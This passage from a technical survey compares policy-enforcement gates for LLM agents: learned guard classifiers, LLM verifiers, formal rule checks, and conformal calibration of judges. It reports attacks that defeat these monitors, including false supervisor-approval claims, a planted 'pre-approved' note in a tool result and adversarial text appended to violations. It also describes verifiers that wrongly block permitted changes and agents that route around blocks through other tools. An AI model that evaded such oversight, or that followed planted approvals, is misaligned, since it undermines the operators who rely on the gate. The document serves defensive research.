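To test generalisation, Wen and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on four of the five websites and tested it on the fifth. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the familiar sites and 90.8% on the new one, so the model had learned more than the peculiarities of particular sites. However, the same procedure produced the rules and labels for all five sites, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a policy written by a company's legal department.

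A second test used unfinished sessions, which are closer to the input a gate receives. Wen and colleagues cut sessions off after one to five steps and relabelled them. Surprisingly, PolicyGuard-4B was most accurate with the least information, scoring 91.0% after one step but only 81.9% after five. The researchers suggest that the first action often reveals where the agent is heading, and that harmless steps afterwards add noise.

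A simpler explanation is that few sessions contain a violation after one step, so a model can score well by rarely reporting violations. Llama-3.2-3B fits this explanation, since it finds few violations in complete sessions (F1 of 27.7%) but reached 90.9% accuracy after one step and 56.9% after five. The high accuracy on very short sessions is therefore weak evidence that PolicyGuard-4B can foresee violations.

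The researchers also used PolicyGuard-4B to check a web agent's actions as it worked. It blocked 72% of the violating actions and made the agent try again. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. These percentages are consistent with 5 and 8 successes in 49 tasks, which would be a gain of three tasks. Blocking an action doesn't give the agent a compliant way to finish the task, so the improvement can be small even if the classifier is accurate.

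### AdaGuard and policies supplied at run time

*ADAGUARD* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) presents AdaGuard, a family of guard classifiers that read a whole policy at once. The training set has 10,939 examples, each with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. The model writes a short analysis and then lists the rules the agent broke, or "NR" if it broke none. An operator can change the policy without retraining the model, because the policy is part of the input.

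A model trained on a few policies could memorise which actions are usually wrong. To prevent this, the training data contains counterfactual pairs, which are two examples that differ in one relevant respect. A policy counterfactual keeps the session and changes the rule, so the 31-hour-old cancellation violates a 24-hour limit but complies with a 48-hour one. A behavioural counterfactual keeps the policy and changes a recorded fact, such as whether the agent carried out a forbidden request or refused it. The researchers also reordered rules, renamed them and added rules that the agent had not broken, to teach the model to ignore such differences.

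Training had two stages. The first was ordinary supervised training on the labelled answers. The second used SafePO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards partly correct answers. Suppose the agent cancels a 31-hour-old booking with a flown flight and breaks both the time limit (rule R1) and the rule on flown flights (R2). If all the responses are short, the rewards are:

| Rules listed by the model | Reward |
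|---|---|
| R1, R2 | 1 |
| R2, R1 (correct rules in the wrong order) | 0.875 |
| R1 only | 0.33 |
| NR | −0.5 |
| An unreadable answer, or a rule that doesn't exist | −1 |

The third value is −0.5 + F_set + 0.25 F_seq, where F_set measures the overlap between the rules the model listed and the correct rules, and F_seq measures how far the two lists agree in order. Both equal 2 · 1/(1 + 2) = 2/3, because the model listed one rule, the correct list has two, and one rule appears in both.

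For each example, SafePO samples eight responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It gives two thirds of the weight to the verdict and one third to the analysis, because otherwise a long analysis would outweigh the few words of the verdict. A second model adjusts the weights of individual words within each part. The reward doesn't depend on whether the analysis is true, so a correct verdict can come with a wrong analysis. An agent that receives this analysis could pass the error on to the customer.

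Feng and colleagues tested AdaGuard on 1,000 new examples from their own dataset, AdaptiveSafety, and on 543 from DynaBench. DynaBench has its own user-defined rules and comes from the developers of another guard classifier, DynaGuard. The miss and false-block rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety: misses | AdaptiveSafety: false blocks | DynaBench: misses | DynaBench: false blocks |
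|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 17.8% | 3.2% | 25.1% | 21.4% |
| AdaGuard, 0.6 billion | 27.2% | 7.6% | 23.6% | 72.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 27.0% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 6.2% | 41.6% | 25.1% | 9.1% |

Each trained classifier does much better on its developers' own benchmark. AdaGuard's largest version had 89.5% accuracy and an F1 of 88.7% on AdaptiveSafety, but 76.8% and 76.1% on DynaBench. DynaGuard had 80.1% accuracy on DynaBench and 64.1% on AdaptiveSafety. A company that uses one of these models with its own policy will probably get results closer to those on the unfamiliar benchmark.

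The number of rules seems to matter less. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, the largest AdaGuard was right in 88.4% of cases, about a point below its overall accuracy. It listed exactly the right rules in 77.2% of these cases, compared with 77.1% overall. However, the long and short policies cover different sessions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

SafePO's contribution is also uncertain. After the second stage, the largest model improved from 88.4% to 89.5% on AdaptiveSafety and from 74.8% to 76.8% on DynaBench, but the 4-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on both. Most of AdaGuard's ability therefore appears to come from the examples. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers evaluated the two stages with slightly different software and did not test the parts of SafePO separately. Feng and colleagues report no speeds, but AdaGuard is probably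 slower than a model that outputs only a label, because it writes its analysis before the verdict.

### Harmful text and forbidden actions

Many companies already use classifiers that detect harmful text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, but these are a poor substitute for a policy check. For example, a call to cancel a 31-hour-old booking is wrong only because one airline has a rule against it. The request itself is harmless and doesn't fit a category such as violence or fraud.

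On PolicyGuardBench, Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 42.5% and an F1 of 59.5%. A program that always answered "violation" would get almost the same scores, because 42.4% of the examples are violations. Used as a gate, Llama Guard 3 would have blocked nearly everything. Llama Guard 2, by contrast, reported almost no violations.

Adding the policy to the prompt doesn't necessarily help. When Feng and colleagues gave the rules to Qwen3Guard, which is also trained to recognise fixed categories of harm, its 8-billion-parameter version caught only 2.25% of the violations on DynaBench. But AdaGuard started from the same family of models, so with suitable training a harmful-text classifier can learn to apply policies.

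*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) compares several kinds of guard. In its third benchmark, ATBench, guards judge whether an agent's session is unsafe. The sessions are long and involve many tools. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (harmful text) | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| AgentDoG-4B (agent sessions) | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
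| PolicyGuard-4B (policies) | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| DynaGuard-4B (policies) | 60.5% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 63.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

A program that always answers "violation" gets an F1 of about 59.5% on PolicyGuardBench and 65.9% on DynaBench. AgentDoG, a classifier for agent sessions, is no better than this baseline on DynaBench and hardly better on PolicyGuardBench. UniGuard, the researchers' own model, is only about five points above the baseline on PolicyGuardBench.

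UniGuard is nevertheless interesting because it has only 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on just 1,000 underlying cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a user's request, a conversation and an agent's tool log. It was trained to represent all versions of a case similarly, using contrastive learning. Without this technique, its F1 on PolicyGuardBench fell from 64.8% to 37.6%. UniGuard's confidence is also better calibrated than that of the other open models, so the gate can send uncertain cases to a person instead of having to allow or block them.

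Results for general models depend on the test set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an F1 of 63.0% on PolicyGuardBench here, whereas Wen and colleagues measured 86.8% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the gap more plausibly comes from differences in the prompt or in how the researchers interpreted the answers. Such differences would also affect any company that writes its own prompt.

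### What a wrong label does

The three training sets got their labels in different ways. In PolicyGuardBench, a language model imitated human labelling. Pham and colleagues took cases from public safety datasets, and a language model rewrote them in new formats, keeping the original labels. If a rewritten tool log leaves out the harmful step, its label is wrong. Feng and colleagues assessed each combination of policy and session afresh, but don't report whether people or a model did this.

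Occasional random labelling errors mostly add noise. A consistent error is worse, because the classifier learns it as if it were part of the policy. Suppose the labelling model accepts only the word "yes" as confirmation and labels every booking change after "sure, go ahead" as a violation. A classifier trained on these labels will block such changes. If the test labels contain the same error, these false blocks will count as correct, and a classifier that allowed the changes would get a lower score.

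A mistake in a formal rule is easier to repair than one in a classifier. An engineer can edit one line of the rule and check the result. To repair a classifier, someone has to find the affected examples, correct their labels and retrain the model, and retraining may not correct every similar case. Supplying the policy at run time, as AdaGuard does, avoids retraining when the rules change, but a model that has learned to apply the rules incorrectly still has to be retrained.

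### How the PolicyGuard verifier works

An LLM verifier uses a general model with a suitable prompt, so it needs no labelled examples of its own. *PolicyGuard* (June 2026, unrelated to PolicyGuard-4B) describes one such verifier. A gate invokes it only for write calls, so the verifier doesn't check lookups or promises the agent makes in conversation.

Before deployment, a language model (GPT 5.4) turns the policy into a checklist for each write tool:

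1. It separates the tools that change something from those that only read.
2. For each write tool, it lists constraints, such as a maximum of five passengers, and requirements. A requirement may name a lookup that the agent must have made or something that must have happened in the conversation, such as the customer's confirmation.
3. It collects rules that concern several tools in a separate file. This file is for human reviewers, and the verifier doesn't receive it.
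4. A reviewing model compares each checklist with the policy and corrects it. It finds omissions or invented requirements in about 5 to 10% of cases.

The researchers compared the finished airline checklists with the policy by hand. The checklists stated 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly. They omitted one, the ban on changing cabin after a flight has been flown. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy, and two of those five had no basis in it. The checklists also gave a free baggage allowance of three bags where the policy allows four. The reviewing model had missed these errors, which are the same kinds that models make when translating a policy into formal rules.

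When the agent proposes a write call, the verifier receives the call, the full policy, the checklist for that tool and the conversation, including tool results. Its prompt describes the policy as authoritative and the checklist as a guide, so that the verifier can overrule an error in the checklist. The prompt also instructs the model to rely only on values that tool results confirm, not on the user's claims. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then returns PASS or BLOCK. If it returns BLOCK, it adds one to three sentences explaining what is missing and what the agent should do next.

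For the late cancellation, the verifier might mark "customer confirmed" as met and "booked within 24 hours" as not met. It would then block the call and instruct the agent to explain that the booking is 31 hours old. If the cancellation were permitted but the customer hadn't confirmed it, the verifier would instruct the agent to ask for confirmation. The verifier has to calculate the booking's age from the two timestamps itself, and no code checks its arithmetic.

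### Checklist, policy and dialogue

The test of the verifier used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with four attempts per task. In 24 of the tasks the agent should refuse a forbidden request, and in 26 it should make a change. The table shows how many tasks GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts. GPT 5.4 was also the verifier unless stated otherwise.

| What checks the call | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Change tasks (of 26) | pass^4 |
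|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 5 | 46% |
| The agent itself, with policy and checklist | 20 | 5 | 50% |
| Verifier with policy but no dialogue | 23 | 0 | 46% |
| Verifier with policy and dialogue | 22 | 2 | 48% |
| **Verifier with policy, dialogue and checklist** | **24** | **5** | **58%** |
| The same, with GPT 5.4-mini as verifier | 22 | 4 | 52% |

When the verifier received only the tool calls and their results, the agent completed no change tasks in 104 attempts. Without the dialogue, the verifier could not tell changes the customer had confirmed from unauthorised ones. This version had the same pass^4 as using no verifier, because it gained five refusal tasks and lost all five change tasks.

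With the dialogue but no checklist, the verifier still blocked too much, and the agent reliably completed only two change tasks. Adding the checklist brought the number back to five. The difference in pass^4 between the two versions is statistically significant for GPT 5.4, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74% and 78%) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (50% and 60%).

The researchers also removed the policy and kept the checklist. The verifier then blocked 60.1% of write calls instead of 44.1%, and the average success rate on change tasks fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. They attribute this to missing context, since the policy helps the verifier identify checklist items that don't apply. But the prompt without the policy also required a BLOCK for any unmet item, whereas the full prompt left the decision to the model. This stricter instruction may account for part of the difference. A verifier that answers in words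 has no numerical threshold to adjust, so its strictness depends largely on its prompt.

With the same policy and checklist, having the agent review its own call raised pass^4 by four points, while using a separate verifier raised it by twelve. Self-checking may help less because the agent has already committed to the call. But the self-checking result comes from only one prompt and one model.

### Changing the model, the domain and the attacker

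Replacing the verifier with GPT 5.4-mini reduced the improvement in pass^4 from twelve points to six. Without a checklist, the smaller verifier did worse than no verifier (44% versus 46%). The checklist therefore seems more important for a weaker model, although these differences amount to only a few tasks. The smaller model ran checks about three times as fast.

Pass^4 rose from 72% to 78% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both agent and verifier, and from 48% to 60% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was both. With the verifier, all three agents completed all 24 refusal tasks in every attempt. The number of change tasks completed in every attempt rose from 13 to 15 for Sonnet and stayed at 5 for GPT 5.4 and 6 for Gemini. Across the three agents, the overall improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the improvement on the 26 change tasks is not (p = 0.56). So the verifier prevents forbidden actions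 without much effect on the agent's ability to carry out permitted ones.

The benefit nearly disappears in the other domains. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom, which is one additional task out of 114 in each. The small gain in retail isn't surprising, because only 7 tasks require a refusal and the agent already handled 6 of them. In telecom, the agent failed most of the refusal tasks with or without the verifier, so checking write calls evidently doesn't address the main problem there.

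In one Gemini run, the verifier wrongly blocked a call because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of literally "yes". In another, it required the agent to formally offer insurance even though the customer had already declined it. Without a verifier, the agent had completed both tasks in all four attempts. With it, the agent completed the first task only once and the second only twice.

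The verifiers also missed some bad calls. The Sonnet verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the Gemini verifier accepted a flight that didn't exist. The airline's tools rejected both calls, so no harm resulted. The prompt included an instruction to rely on tool results, but verifiers, like agents, can fail to follow such instructions.

Attackers can exploit this weakness because the verifier reads the same conversation as the agent. In three tests on the 24 refusal tasks, GPT 5.4 with the verifier still completed most of the tasks in all four attempts. It completed 21 when the customer claimed that a supervisor had approved the request (18 without the verifier), 23 when the customer claimed that the identity check was already complete (17 without), and 22 when a tool result contained a planted note saying "pre-approved" (16 without).

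The planted note is the more worrying attack because it is part of a tool result, and the prompt tells the verifier to trust tool results and distrust users. With the verifier, forbidden write calls reached the airline's system in only 2 of 96 attempts, compared with 11 without a verifier, and the note doesn't seem to have caused either of the 2. But the researchers tried only one wording of the note, and the design doesn't separate a database field from text an attacker has placed beside it. NOMOS and LeanGuard make that separation in code.

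### ShieldAgent: explicit rules with learned inputs

ShieldAgent, which Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li presented in 2025, combines features of both families. A language model extracts rules and the conditions they depend on from policy documents. According to Wen and colleagues, the system then translates these rules into probabilistic circuits, which it uses to check an agent's sequence of actions. A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products that calculates with probabilities instead of the true and false values of an ordinary logical formula.

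ShieldAgent writes its rules in temporal logic, so they can refer to the order of actions. A reviewer can inspect these rules, unlike the parameters of a guard classifier. But learned components still provide some of the inputs. According to *PolicyGuard*, ShieldAgent uses content-moderation services to decide whether some conditions hold, and a program for analysing probabilistic models to evaluate others.

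Such a design could explicitly state the airline's rule that a cancellation requires a recent, unflown booking, but like a solver, it would still depend on a faithful translation of the policy and correct inputs. ShieldAgent has no component that interprets what a customer has agreed to. Its developers tested it only on web tasks without a conversation between agent and user, so the tests don't show how well it would enforce a customer-service policy that depends on consent.

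## What each kind of check guarantees

Test results describe how particular gates performed on particular tasks, while a guarantee also covers untested calls. Both formal and learned checks can have guarantees. A formal guarantee holds for every possible sequence of calls, but a learned check's guarantee only limits its average error rate.

### The formal guarantee and its conditions

If the formal rules are right, the facts are true and every call passes through the gate, no call that the rules forbid will run. LeanGuard's soundness theorem proves that its evaluator applies the rules correctly, but whoever deploys the gate has to make sure that these three conditions hold. The gate will enforce the wrong policy if a rule is mistranslated, and it will apply even a correct rule to the wrong situation if a fact is false.

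The guarantee holds only if every call passes through the gate, a condition that is easy to overlook. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. If the airline's agent can run scripts, a script could contact the booking system directly and cancel a booking without a `cancel_reservation` call.

A programming error can also let calls through unchecked. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports one in the tested version of AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection. After AttriGuard intervened, it could skip the next check, and 18 of 168 sensitive calls went unchecked this way. Most of the 18 were legitimate, but two had an unauthorised effect.

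*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks agents' shell commands by running them, because the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. It runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, holds back its network requests and records its system calls. It translates these into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", which a policy written in Lean allows or denies. Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests only if the policy allows every action. The paper's guarantee assumes that the operating system, the sandbox and the translation into abstract actions work correctly.

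On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether stopped 100% of the in-scope attacks and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The in-scope attacks exclude those through channels that Tether doesn't trace, such as database queries, and those that break no data-flow rule. The 100% is therefore good evidence that the implementation works correctly when the conditions hold, but it doesn't measure how often they hold.

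Even when a guarantee holds, it covers the agent's calls, not their results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes the safety of individual actions from the safety of whole tasks and concludes that no current system reliably connects the two at scale. For example, an agent could cancel a booking and then be unable to pay for the replacement, even though every call it made was permitted.

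A gate that blocks everything also guarantees that nothing it lets through breaks the rule. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) therefore uses two properties. A gate is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, which means it has no misses. It is transparent if it leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule unchanged, which means it has no false blocks.

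### Safety properties

Some rules are impossible for any gate to enforce both soundly and transparently. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. "Never cancel a flown booking" is a safety property because no later call can change the fact that the agent cancelled one. Schneider's example, "Send no messages after reading a file", is another. A monitor can enforce it by remembering only whether the program has read a file.

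Ray applies this idea to agents. The gate receives the calls that have run so far, the proposed call, and answers, assumed to be always correct, to a fixed set of factual questions. It must allow or block the call before it runs, and the call is irreversible. Such a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise the good histories, meaning the sequences of calls that have not yet broken the rule beyond repair. The gate enforces the rule by tracking the history and blocking any call that would turn a good history into a bad one.

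Now take the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", where the confirmation is a separate call after the payment. The agent proposes a payment, and there are two ways the session could continue:

- The agent confirms the payment. The session complies with the rule, so a transparent gate must have allowed the payment.
- The agent never confirms it. The session breaks the rule, so a sound gate must have blocked the payment.

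The gate has to decide on the call before it is clear whether the confirmation will come, and the available information is the same in both cases, so the gate can't be both sound and transparent. The violation never becomes definite later, because the confirmation could still come. The rule remains unenforceable even if the gate can replace the call with a different one or choose at random.

This is impossible because the gate can't take the payment back. Ligatti and colleagues describe a stronger kind of monitor that can hold an action back and release it later, and they prove that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For this rule, the monitor would keep the payment in a queue and send it only when the confirmation arrived. Tether's disposable layer allows this kind of delay for file changes. For a payment, the bank would have to offer a way to reserve the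 money first and transfer it later.

The organisation can also change the rule to a safety property such as "confirm before paying", which may serve the purpose just as well. "Do not end the session without a receipt" is also a safety property, and Agent-C can enforce it, but keeping the session open doesn't guarantee that a receipt will ever follow.

Another option is to add a deadline. Schneider notes that a rule against denying someone a resource forever is not a safety property, but becomes one with a maximum waiting time, because a violation then occurs at a definite moment. "Confirm every payment within ten minutes" is a safety property for the same reason. However, a gate can only refuse calls, so it can't ensure that a confirmation arrives in time. If ten minutes pass without one, the gate can report the violation and block further payments.

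Other rules can't be judged from a single history. Whether secret information has influenced an email depends on what the email would have contained if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what happened. Schneider points out that monitors for information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule than the intended one. FORGE's graph of influences does this too, so some of its unnecessary blocks would remain even with a better implementation.

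Safety properties make it easier to combine several gates, because blocking more calls can never violate such a property. If each gate enforces its own rules and a call must pass every gate, the calls that run obey all the rules. An airline can therefore put a learned check behind a formal one without weakening the formal guarantee, although the false blocks from the two checks will add up.

### Limits on analysing a policy

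Recognising good histories takes memory. To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, a gate can keep a counter for every combination of recipient and day. It allows a transfer of amount v if

amount already sent + v ≤ limit,

and then adds v to the counter. This needs no solver.

Such rules are harder to analyse in advance. A basic question is whether a policy can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every policy if the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, so one can write a policy that blocks a call only if a given program eventually stops. No general procedure can determine whether a program will stop.

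The problem is decidable for a more restricted language. Its counters can only go up, each rule compares a counter only with a fixed number, and one customer's counters are independent of another's. Suppose the airline may pay each customer at most $500 in compensation. Totals of $501 and $9,000 are equivalent because both are over the limit and neither can fall, so the analyser needs to consider only finitely many values. It also needs to consider only one customer, because if any customer can exceed the limit, that customer can do so without the others.

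Analysis of this fragment is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy, though the time may grow exponentially. The fragment covers spending caps, quotas, and rules that require login before access or forbid sending anything after the user has revoked permission. It doesn't cover "a customer's refunds may never exceed their payments", which compares two running totals. A gate can easily enforce that rule on each call, and a particular policy containing it may be easy to analyse. But a language that allows such comparisons freely can again express problems that no analyser can solve.

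### The best trade-off for a learned check

Some facts have no exact test, such as whether an email contains confidential information. If a learned check supplies the answer, the theorem about safety properties no longer applies, because it assumes correct answers. The second part of Ray's theory covers this case.

For a single decision, the information the model receives determines the best possible trade-off between misses and false blocks. No prompt, threshold or combination of models using the same information can do better. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also shows that the optimal method is to block first the cases most over-represented among violations.

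Suppose the evidence available to a judge falls into three levels (the numbers are invented):

| Evidence of a violation | Share of violating calls | Share of compliant calls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 5% |
| Weak | 30% | 15% |
| None | 10% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only calls with strong evidence of a violation, it misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of compliant calls. If it also blocks calls with weak evidence, it misses 10% and wrongly blocks 20%. To reduce misses to 5%, it also has to block a random half of the calls with no evidence, and it then wrongly blocks 60% of compliant calls. A better prompt can't improve on this, because the remaining violations look exactly like most of the compliant calls.

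More information can improve the best possible trade-off and never makes it worse, but an actual model may not use the information. In the test in which Ray swapped the source of an instruction, the source settled every case, so a perfect judge would have got all 123 pairs right. The judge with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs, and the smallest judge did so in every pair. The 7-billion-parameter judge nearly always used the source, but the pairs were constructed for the test, so this doesn't show that it would do as well in real conversations.

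Ahad and colleagues found that a score can also measure the wrong thing. They examined guards that remove parts of the context one at a time to measure how strongly each part influenced a call. These guards treat a call as suspicious if untrusted text influenced it more than the user's request did. In one of their cases, the user asks the agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to look it up, so the result influences the call even though nothing is wrong.

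Ahad and colleagues built 24 such cases and moved one required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, without changing the call itself. The score shifted towards suspicious in all 24, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised call with an unauthorised one. They then tried every possible threshold. With no false alarms on the harmless cases, the guard caught 12 of 48 unauthorised calls with one model and 18 of 48 with the other. The score contains information about attacks, but it mainly measures influence rather than whether the policy permits the call.

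### Misses over a whole conversation

A low miss rate for one call can still mean a high risk over a conversation. If a gate misses a violating call with probability β and the agent makes H violating attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

With a 5% miss rate and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The formula assumes that the misses are independent and that β stays the same. If the agent repeats an identical call and the judge always gives the same answer, the risk stays at 5% even after ten attempts. In the worst case, no two attempts succeed in the same conversation, and the risk reaches 10 × 5% = 50%. An attacker who rewords the request after every refusal could also raise β.

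The formula also assumes that every attempt is a violation. If each call instead has an independent 5% chance of being a violation, the probability of a miss per call falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the risk over ten calls is about 2.5%. The 40% figure is therefore relevant to an attacker or a persistent customer but overstates the risk in ordinary use.

Repeated attempts don't weaken a formal check in this way, because it gives the same result whenever the facts are the same. It is vulnerable to repetition only if a language model extracts the facts anew each time.

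### What conformal calibration certifies

An organisation can choose the threshold of a learned check so that the miss rate comes with a guarantee. The method, called conformal calibration, treats the judge as a black box and works even if its scores are poor. For a single decision, it has four steps:

1. Collect n examples of violating calls.
2. Have the judge score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
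3. For a target miss rate δ, compute k = (n + 1)δ and round down.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every call that scores at least this much.

With 99 examples and a 5% target, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new violating call comes from the same source as these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses the call only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it in one of the five lowest places, so the probability of a miss is at most 5%.

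The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new violations are statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration set. A new policy, a different agent or a change in the customers can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and future calls, so a particular set of 99 examples may give a threshold with an 8% miss rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, in which the miss rate is below the target with high probability over the calibration data. It is designed for judges that have no threshold to adjust, and searches possible prompts for one that meets the target and lets through as many harmless requests as possible.

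The guarantee limits misses but does not limit false blocks, which can be very frequent. Ray calibrated 23 judges on AgentDojo. With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23, including Google's Gemma-2-9B, blocked everything. With a 10% target, Gemma missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant items. With a 20% target, its observed miss rate was 13.8%, but the statistical upper bound was 26.4%, so the data don't confirm that it met the target.

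The 5% result is little evidence about the quality of the judges, because AgentDojo has only 35 violations and Ray used half of them at a time for calibration. With 17 or 18 examples, k rounds down to zero, so no score can serve as the threshold and the gate has to block every call. A 5% target needs at least 19 violating examples. At 10%, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the set, so a single harmless-looking violation can make the gate very strict. More examples would probably have reduced the 78%.

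The test was also unusual because the judges scored bare instructions (97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals), without a tool call or the conversation before it. An attacker's goal such as a payment can look normal without that context. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters wrongly blocked 3% of compliant calls at the 10% target, while one with 3 billion blocked 58%. The share of compliant calls that a calibrated judge blocks therefore depends heavily on the judge and the task, and the 78% is not a reliable estimate for a working gate.

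Protecting a whole conversation is harder than protecting a single call. To keep the risk over ten calls below 5%, the simplest approach is to calibrate each call to 0.5%, which requires at least 199 violating examples. This works even if misses aren't independent. Calibrating on complete conversations, using the lowest violation score in each, needs fewer examples, but those conversations must be exchangeable with future ones.

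A certificate's usefulness also depends on which rate it limits. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones, limits the average share of all actions that are both harmful and executed. If only 2% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, a gate could miss half of them and still meet a 1% limit. Calibrating on violations alone, as Ray does, avoids this problem.

An average can hide other differences too. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that a check can have a good certificate for whole tool calls and still fail on a rare but dangerous argument, such as the account that receives a payment. It therefore calibrates each type of argument separately. The same problem could affect an airline that calibrates one threshold for its entire policy. If most of the examples concerned baggage, the certified miss rate would be a poor guide to the miss rate for refunds.

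### When someone alters the text

The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who changes what the judge reads, because the altered violations no longer resemble the calibration examples. Ray added the same short piece of text to each of the 35 violations and had 11 judges score them again at a fixed threshold. The miss rate rose detectably for 8 of the 11, by 20 to 60 percentage points. It went from 22.9% to 80% for Gemma-2-9B. The result was inconclusive for the other three, two of which, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer violations.

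In theory, an organisation can allow for such attacks. If alterations of a given size can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the certified risk over H calls becomes

δ + H·η.

For one call with a 10% target, a 57-point increase like Gemma's would raise the certificate's limit to 67%. Calibrating to a stricter target could make up for η, but only if η is smaller than the target. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows η. Testing one alteration gives a lower bound on η, but the certificate needs an upper bound that holds for every alteration the attacker might try.

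A formal rule that reads only a trusted database field is unaffected, since the added text never reaches it.

### What happens after a block

A judge's scores on recorded conversations don't determine how it will perform as a gate, because a block changes what the agent does next. Suppose two airline agents behave identically without a gate, and each attempts one forbidden cancellation. When a gate blocks the attempt, one agent apologises and stops, while the other tries to refund the customer through a different tool. Their recordings without a gate are identical, so no analysis of them can show which agent will need further blocking. Ray proves this for a pair of systems with the same structure.

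Recorded runs are sufficient for evaluating a guard that ends the run at the first block, because there is no later behaviour to predict. *SafeMCP* (2026) therefore scores such guards on recorded runs, and uses a live agent to test guards that regenerate actions or remove tools.

Ray also ran live tests on AgentDojo, with 949 attacked episodes for each gate. The agent was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and smaller or equal-sized Qwen models served as judges:

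| | No gate | 3-billion judge | 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Proposed calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Task success | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks by blocking more than three quarters of all calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge did little harm, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

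These results would have been hard to predict from scores on fixed examples. In the source test, the 7-billion-parameter judge was far better than the 3-billion-parameter judge at recognising an unauthorised instruction. On AgentDojo's banking instructions, Gemma-2-9B ranked a violation above a compliant item in 92% of pairs, compared with 73% for the 3-billion-parameter judge. But in the live banking tasks, the 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 12 to 0 of 144, while Gemma at its strictest tested setting reduced them only to 9. Much of this difference is due to their thresholds, which led the 3-billion-parameter judge to block 91% of the calls and Gemma 35%.

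In a repeat of the test with 389 pairs of episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter judge and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes these five as proof that a block can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of the five may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks with the judge rose from 4 to 9 between the two runs, which used the same tasks and settings.

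Ahad and colleagues followed individual blocks to the end of the task. In runs where planted text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 13 calls that would have carried out the selected unauthorised action, and in 12 of these cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. AttriGuard also blocked nine authorised calls, and the user lost the intended result in all nine. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agents recover far more easily from a correct block than from a false one. After a false block, the agent may have no other way to complete the task.

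*TACT-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When compiled rules blocked a call, 91.7% of conversations still ended in the correct state, compared with 64.6% when an LLM verifier with a checklist blocked one. The verifier intervened in harmless conversations much more often than the rules did. In 101 of these conversations it never approved the authorised call, and 100 of them failed.

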